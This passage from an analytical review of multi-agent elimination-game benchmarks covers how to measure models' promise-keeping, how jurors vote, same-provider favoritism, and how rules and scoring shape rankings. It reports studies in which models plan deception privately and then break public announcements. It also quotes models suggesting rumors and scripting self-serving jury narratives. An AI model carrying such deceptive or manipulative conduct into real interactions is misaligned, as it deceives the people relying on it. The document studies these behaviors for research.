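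The promise-keeping rate is the number of kept promises divided by the number that a ballot could test. Suppose researchers find 110 promises by one model:

| Promise | Found | Testable | Ballot matched | Ballot didn't match, no exception claimed | Ballot didn't match, exception claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to vote against a player | 50 | 50 | 35 | 5 | 10 |
| To vote against a named target | 40 | 30 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
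| To reach the final together | 20 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 60 | 15 | 15 |

Ten of the named targets had already left the game. Ten promises about the final could not be tested because other players voted out one of the partners first.

The model kept 75 of 90 promises (83%) if every claimed exception counts as a kept promise, and 60 of 90 (67%) if each counts as broken. Leaving out those 15 cases gives 60 of 75 (80%), but this overstates how reliably the model keeps its promises, because promises with exceptions are left out only when the model claims the exception and still count when it keeps them.

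The way claimed exceptions are counted can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model makes 100 plain promises and keeps 80. Another attaches an exception to each of its 100 promises, votes as promised 60 times and claims the exception the other 40 times. The second model's rate is 60% if claimed exceptions count as broken promises and 100% if they don't, while the first model's is 80% either way. Researchers should publish both versions of the rate, and ideally have someone who hasn't seen the ballot judge whether each exception applied.

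The rate also needs comparing with chance. With n players left, someone voting at random keeps a no-vote promise with probability (n − 2)/(n − 1) and a promise to vote against a named target with probability 1/(n − 1). With seven players left, that is 83% and 17%. One way to adjust for this is

(share kept − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance).

With seven players left, a model that keeps 90% of its promises not to vote for a particular player scores 0.40. A model that keeps only 70% of its promises to vote for a named target scores higher, at 0.64.

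A high rate of kept promises can mean little, as round 3 of Murphy's sample game shows. Four no-vote pacts were clearly in force: XTFR with ZJLW, XTFR with PXBB, QSZX with FDDZ, and QSZX with PXBB. Each pact contained two promises. The players kept seven of these eight promises; PXBB broke its promise to QSZX. But with five players left, random voters would keep six of the eight on average.

Even if voters keep their promises more often than chance would predict, the promises may not have influenced their votes, since the voters might have chosen the same targets anyway. Promises are most informative when the voter had a reason to break them. For example, with three players left, a voter who has promised to take the stronger opponent to the final would gain by voting against that opponent.

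Broken promises should be measured as a share of promises made, because models differ greatly in how often they bargain, and those that rarely make deals have few chances to break one. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) sorts models' private messages in a game where they vote for a manager. Per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), Claude offered to trade votes for rewards 19.6 times, Qwen 19.2 times, and GPT-4o 0.5 times.

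### What models say and do in other games

The best measurements of the gap between models' words and actions come from games without elimination votes. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games with three to five players. Each player received an assigned announcement of its action, and the model saw all the announcements before choosing its real action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

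That figure needs careful interpretation because the models hadn't written the announcements, so they may have been more likely to ignore them. Some departures also hurt nobody. In one of the games, at least one player must volunteer to take a loss, or everyone loses heavily. If three players have announced that they will volunteer, one can back out without harm as long as another still volunteers.

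The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 of the departures. Most models' reasoning usually didn't acknowledge breaking a promise, and neither does PXBB's rationale for voting against QSZX. But a model can remember a promise without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of each of the same six games. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action, and then chose its action. An announcement that differed from the plan was false when made. If the two matched but the action differed, the model changed its decision after the announcement.

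How often models broke their word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish, but only 15.3% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depends on the least hard-working player. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in that second game, but did so 61.9% of the time in a volunteering game. A single honesty score for each model would hide these differences, and none of the rates can be assumed to apply to elimination votes.

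In the games where models broke their word most often, they had already planned over 90% of the breaches in private. In the volunteering game, however, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches. It usually planned and announced the same action, then did something else after hearing from the other players.

The instructions may have encouraged planned deception. Models were told to maximize their own outcome and were asked separately what they would do and what they would announce, which suggests that the two could differ. A model could also break its announcement in a way that helped others. Llama 4 Maverick usually said it would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left its whole group better off than GPT-5.2's group.

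Some models became more honest with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke its word every time in the first round, but only 6% of the time in the second and 12–28% after that. Players saw everyone's actions after each round. If that visibility made Claude more honest, secret ballots in elimination games should weaken the effect.

Models also differed in how far they trusted each other. A single Llama agent playing the Diner's Dilemma with four copies of Claude earned an average of 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments. The *Golden Balls* finalists, by contrast, trusted promises too little. They were no more likely to split with an opponent who had made a promise, even though promises were informative. Because Agent Island mixes models from many providers, a model that trusts pacts too readily could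 be at a serious disadvantage.

Researchers could apply the same method to Agent Island. Murphy's logs include the promises, the ballots and some models' reasoning, which could serve as the private plan. The test would need to be slightly stricter, because a voter with several possible targets might plan to vote against one player, promise to vote against another and then vote against a third. The promise would be false, but the vote wouldn't follow the plan. A ballot should count as a planned betrayal only if it breaks the promise and matches the plan.

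## How eliminated players choose the winner

In both main benchmarks for language models, every player who leaves joins the jury. Each elimination therefore brings the survivors closer to the final and adds a voter who may resent them.

A player's chance of winning the game is its chance of reaching the final multiplied by its chance of beating the other finalist once there. Suppose a player who stays loyal to a partner has a 0.5 chance of reaching the final and a 0.6 chance of winning it. Voting the partner out raises the first chance to 0.7 but angers the jury, which lowers the second to 0.4. The player's overall chance falls from 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A player who thought only about survival would betray the partner and be slightly less likely to win.

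Betraying the partner improves your chance of winning the game only if it raises your chance of reaching the final by a larger factor than it lowers your chance of winning the jury vote. Here it raises the first by a factor of 1.4 and lowers the second by a factor of 1.5. If the jury were a little more forgiving and left you a 0.45 chance, your overall chance would be about 0.32, and betrayal would be the better choice.

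### What one grudge costs

Agent Island has five jurors, so a finalist needs three votes. If four jurors are each equally likely to vote for either finalist, the fifth juror's attitude matters a lot:

| Fifth juror | Your chance of winning the final |
|---|---|
| Certain to vote for you | 69% |
| Equally likely to vote for either finalist | 50% |
| Certain to vote against you | 31% |

If betraying a partner turns an undecided juror into a hostile one, your chance of reaching the final has to rise by more than 60% to make up for it. Turning two undecided jurors hostile this way cuts your chance of winning the final to 13%. If other players vote your partner out, that partner may become a reliable vote for you.

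These figures apply when the juror has no grudge against the other finalist. If both finalists voted against the same juror, the grudges may cancel out, which gives bloc partners a reason to cast their unpopular votes together. In Murphy's sample game, the finalists XTFR and PXBB voted alike in every round but the first, so only two jurors had received more votes from one finalist than from the other. WGWF had received one vote from XTFR and none from PXBB, and FDDZ had received two from PXBB and one from XTFR. Past votes therefore gave the jury little reason to prefer either finalist.

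### What jurors say they reward

The best evidence on jurors' reasons comes from lechmazur's early 2025 summaries of why juries in the Elimination Game rejected four models. Jurors criticized Amazon Nova Pro for manipulative tactics and self-serving decisions. They thought Mistral Large 2 had put short-term gains ahead of trust, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku had lacked transparency and tended to be opportunistic. Llama 3.3 70B lost for similar reasons. In all four summaries, jurors credited their preferred finalists with integrity.

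Jurors were less consistent about adaptability, as voters had been in earlier rounds. They counted it against Mistral Large 2 but in favor of the finalists who beat Llama 3.3 70B.

It's hard to know how much integrity the winners had. Anyone who reaches the final of the Elimination Game has cast at least six elimination votes, and the summaries don't compare the two finalists' promises with their votes. A juror might also prefer a finalist for some other reason and then describe that finalist as the honest one. Researchers could calculate each finalist's promise-keeping rate from the logs and count how often the jury chose the finalist with the higher rate.

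Jurors gave different reasons in a single demonstration game by Opper, in which the players' names were visible. All four voting models chose Kimi over Sonar. They praised Kimi for always voting with the majority and never receiving an elimination vote, and one argument against Sonar was that it had once voted with the losing side. The jurors were praising safe votes, which have little to do with keeping promises, but one game is not enough to tell which standard is more common.

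### How finalists present their betrayals

Finalists seem to expect jurors to value integrity. In the Elimination Game, Grok 2 told jurors, "Choose integrity; choose me", and o1 said it had "kept my word". In another message, possibly from a different game, o1 suggested that it and a partner "spread a subtle rumor" to turn two rivals against each other. If nearly every finalist claims integrity, jurors can't use the claim to choose between them.

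Some players planned their jury speeches while they were still voting people out. DeepSeek R1 told a partner that once P8 was gone, they would "frame jury narrative: our alliance as strategic, loyal". Gemini 2.0 Flash offered to praise another player's "strategic brilliance" to the jury. Gemini 2.0 Pro told a partner that if they both reached the final, it would try to persuade the jury to vote against it, though the partner would have had no way to enforce that offer.

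A finalist can also try to turn jurors against its opponent by blaming the opponent for their eliminations. For example, QwQ-32B told jurors that P2's ruthless tactics "directly led to eliminations like yours".

Other finalists presented themselves as the more active player. Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 2.0 Pro each accused an opponent of having "played a more passive game". This argument is risky because a finalist who takes credit for eliminations also reminds jurors of the finalist's part in eliminating them.

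In the sample game that Murphy excerpts, both finalists presented their votes against jurors as evidence of good character. XTFR described its vote against its partner ZJLW as "rule-first, not loyalty-first". PXBB emphasized that it had told FDDZ and QSZX about its votes against them, and called this transparency "costly in the moment". PXBB also told the jury that FDDZ and QSZX, two of the five jurors, had dragged the game into suspicion about alliances, but still won.

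Neither finalist apologized, and an apology might not have helped much. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) studied how models divide points between members of different groups and found that, after a betrayal, a public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired relations better than an apology or compensation did.

### Whether jurors check the record

Jurors in Agent Island could catch some false or misleading claims. For example, XTFR claimed that its pacts had always allowed exceptions, but its round 1 pact with ZJLW hadn't, and ZJLW had been part of the conversation in which they made it. PXBB's speech listed its round 3 vote against QSZX, so QSZX could see that PXBB had broken their pact.

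Each juror can check only part of the game's record. Ballots are secret, and jurors see only the private talks they took part in. A juror's memory of the game may also omit a promise that seemed unimportant at the time. However, players sometimes learn or guess how others voted. In the Elimination Game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet once questioned a partner about "your vote against P1 last round".

Other research on language models as judges suggests that presentation matters. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of models compared pairs of answers in both orders. They chose whichever answer came first 78% of the time, and picked a different winner in 55% of cases when the order was reversed. The models were fairly old, though, and a juror who has played a whole game has more to go on than two short answers. Murphy has the finalists speak in random order, so no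 model benefits on average, but the order could still decide a close final. One could check the logs to see whether the first speaker wins more than half the time.

Researchers could measure the effect of the speeches directly by asking jurors to vote before and after hearing them. They could also change one fact in a speech, for example by removing PXBB's round 3 vote against QSZX from its list. If QSZX then became more likely to support PXBB, that would suggest QSZX was relying on the speech. If QSZX's vote stayed the same, it may have inferred the betrayal without the speech, or the betrayal may not have affected its choice.

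### Jurors and finalists from the same provider

In the most detailed analysis of jury votes, Murphy tested whether models favor finalists from their own provider, the company that developed them. Murphy used only finals between models from two different providers, so each juror from either company chose between its own provider's model and a rival's. No model appears twice in a game, so jurors can't vote for copies of themselves.

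For each juror i and finalist j, let y(i,j) be 1 if the juror voted for that finalist and 0 otherwise. Let s(i,j) be 1 if they come from the same provider and 0 otherwise. Murphy's regression is

y(i,j) = α(provider of j) + β × s(i,j) + error.

In Murphy's regression, the chance that a juror votes for a finalist is a baseline for the finalist's provider, plus β if the juror comes from the same provider. Murphy fits it by ordinary least squares, with margins of error that allow for dependence between votes in the same game.

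Across 3,601 juror–finalist pairs, β is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 11.8. (The odd total is a small puzzle, since each juror should contribute two pairs.) Murphy then estimated a separate effect for each provider:

| Finalist's provider | Baseline chance of a juror's vote | Extra chance if the juror shares the provider | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 61% | +15.7 points | 10.2 to 21.3 |
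| Google | 41% | +10.4 points | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 41% | +7.5 points | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | 50% | +3.7 points | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| All others | 45% | +3.8 points | −6.7 to 14.3 |

The baselines come from the regression with a single β. Only OpenAI's effect is clearly different from zero. Anthropic's effect has a p-value of 0.18 and is about three standard errors smaller than OpenAI's, so the gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates for Google and xAI are too imprecise to conclude much about either company.

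Without the baselines, a provider's popularity with all jurors could be mistaken for loyalty from its own. Suppose no juror had any loyalty, and OpenAI finalists won 61% of everyone's votes. OpenAI's own jurors would then choose the OpenAI finalist 61% of the time and its rival 39%, which could look like a 22-point bias. In Awuni and colleagues' data, this kind of comparison showed that Qwen judges had a 16-point bias towards Qwen answers and Yi judges had none towards Yi answers. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, the bias was 7.6 points for both. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), earlier studies of self-preference often had this problem.

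Murphy's comparison group isn't neutral, though. When an OpenAI finalist faces an Anthropic finalist, the jurors from outside OpenAI include any from Anthropic, who may favor the Anthropic finalist. If a fifth of the comparison group shares the rival's provider and is equally loyal to it, a gap of 8.3 points means that each loyal juror is about 6.9 points more likely than a neutral juror to vote for its own provider's finalist.

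An effect of this size rarely decides a final on its own. Suppose each of five jurors is equally likely to vote for either finalist. If one juror becomes 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a particular finalist, that finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to 53%. If two jurors each become 15.7 points more likely to do so, it rises to 62%. Murphy points out that a model's measured skill may therefore depend partly on which opponents it draws.

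The votes might also reflect what happened earlier in the game. If models from one provider tend to make pacts and spare each other, a juror may have good reasons to support the finalist from its own provider. The poor records of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini suggest that OpenAI's models don't protect each other much, but Murphy's regression doesn't include past pacts or votes. Controlling for whether the finalist had a pact with the juror or had voted against it would show how much of the effect remains.

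### How jurors can favor relatives they can't identify

The anonymous labels in Agent Island don't prevent this kind of bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight unlabelled answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answer. When the researchers revealed the models' names, the bias weakened slightly.

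The differences between companies resemble those in Agent Island. The two OpenAI judges favored their own answers by 2.94 and 2.22 places, and the two Anthropic judges by 0.97 and 0.65. However, these judges ranked their own work, which jurors in Agent Island never do. When Awuni and colleagues excluded judges' own answers, judges still supported their own family's answers 6.7 points more than other judges did.

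The ranking of companies may not hold for every task or generation of models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not, though Awuni and colleagues found a small preference among Llama judges.

Jurors might recognize a related model's writing, but models are generally bad at this. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models had written a text did little better than chance. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found that success depends heavily on how researchers ask the question, and that models tend to identify text as their own when they rate it highly. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favored their own output more when they identified it as their own, but they may have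 identified it that way because they already rated it highly.

A juror may favor a model from its own family without recognizing it, because speech that resembles what the juror would have written can seem clearer or more natural. Awuni and colleagues measured this resemblance by calculating how likely each judge was to produce each word of an answer. Judges gave the words in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave the words in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the judges' estimated preference for their own family by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

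A further experiment supports the idea that style matters. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so the sets carried no writing style. The judges no longer favored their own sets. But familiar wording probably doesn't fully explain the preference. In the rubric study, judges still favored their own code when the texts they compared were about equally predictable to them.

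Jurors may also share standards with finalists from the same provider. If a company trains its models to value explicit rules, its jurors may reward any finalist who explains every vote by a rule, as XTFR and PXBB did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether judges favor models whose answers resemble their own, and Awuni and colleagues report that they do. Stronger models may share standards too, so some of OpenAI's effect could come from strong jurors preferring strong finalists.

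Researchers could use the logs to separate these explanations. They could have an unrelated model rewrite both final speeches in the same style and then rerun the vote. If jurors still favored the finalist from their own provider, style alone couldn't explain the preference. Researchers could also show the speeches to jurors who hadn't played. If those jurors had the same preference, it couldn't come from alliances formed during the game.

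A small preference may show up unusually easily in a jury vote. Chen found that simply telling models which group they belonged to had a large effect only when they gave up nothing by favoring that group. The effect collapsed once they could keep points for themselves. An eliminated player has already lost, so it gives up nothing by choosing either finalist. Chen also found that the stronger models went by an individual's own record when it conflicted with the group's, which suggests that a clear betrayal might outweigh any loyalty to a provider.

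Visible names could add a separate bias. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models gave more weight to answers labelled as coming from their own group and less to those from outsiders, and the distrust of outsiders was the stronger effect. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that models' concern for each other's welfare is mostly for models in their own family. In Agent Island, a juror could act on such concern only if it worked out which finalist belonged to its family.

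### Juries on *Survivor*

There is little quantitative research on how human jurors vote. In *Creating the Perfect Final Tribal*, Carneiro examined the five winners from *Survivor*'s first 40 seasons who received every jury vote, and rated them as mostly likeable and rarely confrontational. These ratings broadly match model jurors' stated preferences. But seven other winners had similar ratings, with no statistically significant difference. The study also didn't rate the losing finalists on the same scale, so it can't show which traits win a final.

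The unanimous winners had received between zero and five elimination votes during their seasons. Carneiro notes that many finalists whom nobody had voted against lost, so the kind of clean record that Opper's models favored isn't enough to win over a human jury. A central place in the alliances isn't enough either. Carneiro cites an analysis by Quinn Theobald (2021), who tried to predict the winners of 40 seasons using two measures of finalists' positions in the alliance network. The predictions were correct 37.5% and 32.5% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing.

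The closest human equivalent of sharing a provider may be starting in the same tribe. Carneiro concludes that a shared tribe makes no difference, because unanimous winners had anywhere from one original tribemate on a jury of seven to seven on a jury of ten. But tribemates and strangers all choose the same person in a unanimous vote, so these seasons can't show whether tribemates are more loyal, and close votes would be a better test.

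Gender is a better comparison for Murphy's regression. Sophie Truscott (2017) studied the first 33 seasons and found that jurors' own gender didn't seem to affect their votes. Yet women did much worse than men in the jury votes that O'Mara Kunz and colleagues studied. If both results are right, male and female jurors shared a preference for male finalists. In Murphy's terms, men would have a higher baseline, and β, the extra support from jurors in the same group, would be close to zero. OpenAI's finalists had a higher baseline and also received extra support from OpenAI jurors.

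## How rules and scoring shape the results

A model's record in an elimination game depends on the rules as well as the model. Researchers have deliberately varied only a few of these rules. For most of the others, the best evidence comes from a different kind of game. A dash means that no test is known.

| Rule | Test in an elimination game | Closest test in another game |
|---|---|---|
| Talk before the vote | Public statements only; no discussion | Public and private messages in an investment game |
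| Secret ballots | – | Open and hidden punishments in the investment game |
| Tie-breaks | – | – |
| Visible identities | – | Model names revealed in the investment game |
| Speaking order and length | – | Early and late seats across 18 games |
| Memory | Written impressions of other players | – |
| Personas | Outgoing and aloof characters | – |
| Wording of the prompt | – | Strategy advice in Werewolf |

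### Private and public talk

If players can only talk in public, they have to name a target while the target is listening. This does little harm to a bloc with a majority, but it should weaken a smaller bloc by showing outsiders whom to unite against. It should also make double-dealing harder, because everyone hears every promise.

The Elimination Game's public-only version is the most direct test of how private talk affects the game. lechmazur published its results as a ranking of models, which can show which models rely on private talk. Finding out whether blocs became weaker would require comparing the votes in the two versions. The difference may be smaller than the rules suggest, because private messages don't always stay private. In one log, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complained, "P2 now knows about our alliance from exposed chat logs!"

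He and colleagues went further and removed all discussion. Votes in their *Survivor* became more scattered, but the effect was far larger on the final split in Dead Last, where the last three players agreed in 40% of finals with discussion and 2% without. Three players who can't talk have little chance of choosing the same split, particularly as 100 points don't divide evenly by three.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* tested public and private messages separately in an investment game. In each round, five copies of a model each had 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the players. A player got back only 0.32 tokens for each token it put in, but the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

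On average, players contributed something 59% of the time when they couldn't talk, 70% with private messages only, and 92% with public messages, whether or not they could also talk in private. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less often with private messages (31.5%) than when it couldn't talk (55.5%). Private messages alone were therefore a poor way to get a whole group to cooperate. They should be more useful in an elimination game, where a bloc has to coordinate only some of the players against the rest.

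### Secret ballots

Secret ballots should make betrayal less risky, since the victim may never learn who did it. Contestants on *The Weakest Link* see each other's votes and often retaliate. Open ballots would also let a bloc check that its members had voted as agreed, and give jurors a reliable record of each finalist's votes.

Voting in the two main benchmarks is only partly secret, because players learn how many votes they received. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted that the votes against it were "now totaling 4". Suppose two partners agree to vote against P4. If P4 receives only one vote, the loyal partner knows that the other broke the deal, but if P4 receives four, the loyal partner can't tell. A broken deal is therefore hardest to detect when many other players also vote against the agreed target.

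The closest experiment again comes from the investment game. One player, the manager, could punish others by taking tokens from them. Depending on the version, these punishments were visible to everyone, visible only to the target, or anonymous. The share of promises that players broke rose from 0% in the fully visible version to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok in the anonymous one. DeepSeek broke none in any version, and Qwen broke about 21% in both the fully visible and anonymous versions.

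These changes are small and come from five trials per condition, with no estimate of chance variation. The experiment is also only loosely comparable to ballots, because it hid the manager's actions, not the players'. Replaying Agent Island with published ballots would be a better test and easy to run.

### Ties broken by past votes or by lot

Ties are common in small groups. If everyone voted at random, the vote would tie 34% of the time with five players left, 26% with four and 25% with three. Real votes are more concentrated, but at least one of the five votes in Murphy's sample game was a tie.

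The tie-break rule can change which opponent it is best to vote against. In the earlier example, Ada, Ben and Cy had strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and the final was head-to-head. When a random draw settled ties, Ada and Cy could remove Ben in equilibrium only because Cy would have risked a three-way tie by voting against Ada instead.

Now suppose that ties go against the player with the most past votes, as they eventually do in the Elimination Game, and that this player is Ada. If all three players tie, nobody is left to vote again, so the running total should decide and Ada leaves. Cy can therefore switch to voting against Ada without risk, because she leaves whatever Ben does, and Cy's chance of winning rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Removing Ben is no longer an equilibrium, which leaves removing Ada as the only one.

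If Cy has the most past votes instead, a three-way tie removes Cy. Switching is then worthwhile only if Ben is more than 75% likely to vote against Ada, compared with 40% under a random draw. A running total therefore makes a strong player easier to remove if they have received votes throughout the game, and harder to remove if they have avoided them. No published analysis compares how models vote under the two rules.

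### Names, speaking order and length

If players could see each other's model names, they could vote on reputation, as some models did in Opper's polls, and openly favor models from their own provider. In the investment game, however, revealing every player's model changed nothing. It also made little difference whether the prompt described the other players as people, AI systems, a mixture or unknown. Five of the six models contributed 96–100% of the time under every description.

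These groups had an elected manager and could talk freely, so nearly everyone was already cooperating, which left almost no room for names to affect cooperation. An elimination vote, however, always removes a player, and names could still influence which one.

Speaking either early or late might help a player. The last speaker can answer everyone else, while an early speaker can influence what the others debate, as PXBB may have done with "disclosure-policing". He et al. calculated separate ratings for models in early and late seats across 18 games, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Seating therefore hardly affects which models rank highest, at least over many kinds of game. Early or late seats could still carry an advantage, since one that helped all models similarly would not change their ranking.

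Players in Agent Island often attach exceptions to their pacts, while those in the Elimination Game seem to make plainer promises. This may be because of a word limit rather than because the models are more willing to commit themselves. Elimination Game players have only 30 words for their last private message, which leaves little room for exceptions.

Long messages may also hurt a player's chances. In *Time to Talk* (2025), a language model joined groups of people playing Mafia by text, and players who talked too much were more likely to be voted out. But players under suspicion have more reason to talk, so the suspicion may have come first. Running the same game with limits of 30 and 300 words would better test whether length itself matters.

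### Memory and personas

Better memory should help players keep track of promises, take revenge and judge finalists. Agent Island's players write their own memories of the game, so they may lose details that players in the Elimination Game can look up.

A model with access to the game record may still use it poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned on one partner because of the partner's "inability to track basic game state", so a player that tracks the game poorly can lose allies. Thudium and colleagues found no benefit from having agents write impressions of their opponents, but all their agents already had a memory system that retrieved events by recency, importance and relevance, so the experiment tested the effect of extra notes and not of memory itself. Nobody seems to have compared players who have a full transcript with players who have only a summary.

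Assigning personas has the clearest tested effect of any rule here. With equal numbers of outgoing and aloof characters, each outgoing one was more than four times as likely to win as an aloof one. This gap is larger than the one between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in Agent Island. The published rules of the two main benchmarks don't assign personas, so a model's default manner may affect its chances in the same way. A developer could change a model's rank just by making it more talkative or less abrasive.

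*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* also varies how the prompt describes a player, but the finding in its title may not apply to other games. In its voting game, players win if few enough of them remain before a deadline, so cooperating means joining a vote to remove someone.

### What players read about winning

A model playing to win should accept a higher risk of early elimination than one playing to last as long as possible. Models may not make this distinction reliably, even when the rules are clear. In a bargaining game that He and colleagues ran, two players repeatedly divided ten tokens, and whoever had more at the end won. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half, although each one increased its opponent's lead. GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76% of its games, compared with 56% for GPT-5-mini.

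Advice in the prompt can change votes considerably. He et al. had GPT-5-mini write itself a strategy guide for Werewolf after reading only the rules. The guide recommended voting against someone to see who defended them. Villagers who followed it cast 48% of their votes against a werewolf, down from 68% without it. A guide based on ten practice games worked much better, at least for the werewolves, whose win rate rose from 37% to 67%. A benchmark score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

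The game's vocabulary may also affect how models play. Thudium and colleagues never mentioned *Survivor* to their agents, but words such as "tribe" and "immunity idol" led some of them to quote the show's motto. These agents may have been recalling strategies that fans discuss online instead of working out their own. Researchers could test this by rewriting the same rules in neutral language and checking whether the models still form blocs and turn on partners at the same points.

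### Stakes and money

Murphy lists the lack of any reward for winning as a limitation of Agent Island. The investment game suggests that a reward could change how models play. When the elected manager received a salary of five tokens per round, private offers to trade favors for votes became more common:

| Model | Offers without a salary, per 100 agent-rounds | Offers with a salary |
|---|---|---|
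| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six models bargained more when holding office earned them tokens, even though the tokens were worth nothing outside the game. A test without a prize might therefore fail to reveal deals that the same models would make if there were one.

The Buyout Game lets players spend money in an elimination game, which could also protect the strongest player. Suppose the winner among Ada, Ben and Cy gets 100 coins, and players can buy votes with their own savings. Ben and Cy are about to remove Ada, the strongest of the three. If Cy instead joins Ada against Ben, Cy's expected prize falls from 33 coins to 25, while Ada's rises from 0 to 75. Both would be better off if Ada paid Cy 20 coins to switch.

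Ben stands to lose 67 coins, so he should make Cy a counteroffer. The weakest player could then earn more from selling a vote than from trying to win. If players start with unequal savings, the result may depend on who can afford the vote rather than on who is the greatest threat. This assumes that Cy votes as agreed after taking the money.

### Scoring the full order or only the winner

The Elimination Game uses TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for matching players in online games. TrueSkill gives each model an estimated skill and a measure of uncertainty. It treats a model's performance in a game as its skill plus random noise, and the finishing order as the order of these performances. A model's rating rises when it finishes above others, and rises most when those opponents had higher ratings. A model also gets more credit for finishing second than fifth.

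Murphy uses a Plackett–Luce model, in which

chance that player i wins = skill of i / sum of the skills of all players at the table.

Murphy estimates each model's skill using only the winner of each game, so finishing second counts no more than finishing last. Beating strong opponents raises a model's estimated skill more than beating weak ones.

Suppose two models, Steady and Bold, each play 60 seven-player games at separate tables, against six opponents with a skill of 1. Steady comes second in every game. Bold wins 20 games and is eliminated first in the other 40.

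| | Steady | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Average place | 2 | 5 |
| Opponents outlasted | 83% | 33% |
| Games won | 0 | 20 |
| Skill estimated from winners only | About 0.1 | About 3 |

TrueSkill would rank Steady far above Bold, since Bold finishes below any given opponent two-thirds of the time. Agent Island's ranking would place Bold among the top five models, because a player with a skill of 3 wins a third of such games (3/(3 + 6)). Steady would rank below all 49 models.

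The two records could come from different ways of voting. Steady might be a loyal bloc member who casts safe votes and always takes a more popular partner to the final. Bold might attempt an optional betrayal early in every game, and either take control or get voted out. Loyalty looks like the better strategy under TrueSkill, while betrayal looks better under the winner-only method.

Scoring the full finishing order also makes threat elimination look less valuable. Removing Ada instead of Ben in the three-player vote raises Cy's chance of winning by a third, but Cy finishes at least second either way. In a game that began with seven players, the expected share of opponents that Cy outlasts rises only from 87.5% to 88.9%. A model that never removed threats late in the game could still do well on the Elimination Game's leaderboard.

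Scoring can influence how models vote only if they know about it, but it influences which votes readers consider good either way. lechmazur also publishes each model's number of first places and the share of finals it wins, which helps separate survivors from winners.

Murphy concedes that the winner-only method takes longer to identify skill. A seven-player game has seven possible winners but 5,040 possible finishing orders, so the full order carries much more information. The extra information is useful only if finishing third takes more skill than finishing sixth, which may not be true if opponents recognize a strong player and vote it out early.

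### What the ratings assume

Both methods give each model a single skill level that doesn't depend on who else is playing. Under Plackett–Luce, adding a player always lowers everyone else's chance of winning. Competent threat elimination would break this rule. For example, Ada could win only if Zoe, a stronger player, joined and drew the others' votes. Plackett–Luce will therefore describe results less accurately as models get better at removing threats.

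Jurors' preference for finalists from their own provider also conflicts with the assumption, and the ratings don't adjust for it.

He and colleagues, who base their ratings on comparisons between every pair of players in a game, found little sign that a model's rating depends on its opponents. When they recalculated each model's rating against strong, middling and weak opponents separately, the rating changed by 8 points on average, or about one percentage point in the chance of beating an equal opponent. However, *Survivor* and Dead Last made up only 6% of the games, and the researchers grouped opponents by strength, not by provider.

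The pool of models in Agent Island also changed over time. Murphy dropped some because they kept losing, cost too much or had unreliable providers, though their old games still count. Models therefore faced opponents of different strength, which can make raw win rates misleading. OpenAI's o3 won 26% of its 46 games and Claude Opus 4.7 won 22% of its 268, yet Opus has the higher skill estimate, 2.07 against 1.50. These figures imply that o3's opponents had an average skill of about 0.7, compared with about 1.25 for Opus's opponents.

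Models with very few games have odd rankings. GPT-5.2 Pro ranks seventh after winning two of its five games. GPT-5.4 Pro lost its only game but ranks 20th, eight places above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which won 22 of 289. Murphy's method starts every model at a skill of 1, and a single loss barely changes that estimate. The published range for GPT-5.4 Pro, from 0.02 to 3.35, is a better guide to its skill than its rank is.

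Chance strongly affects the results even when many games are played. When He and colleagues replayed *Survivor* with the same models in the same seats, the winner changed 73% of the time, compared with the 83% expected if all six players were equally likely to win. When games were split randomly in half, the rankings from the two halves also agreed less for the *Survivor* and Dead Last family than for any other family in the collection.

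### What a fair comparison with people would need

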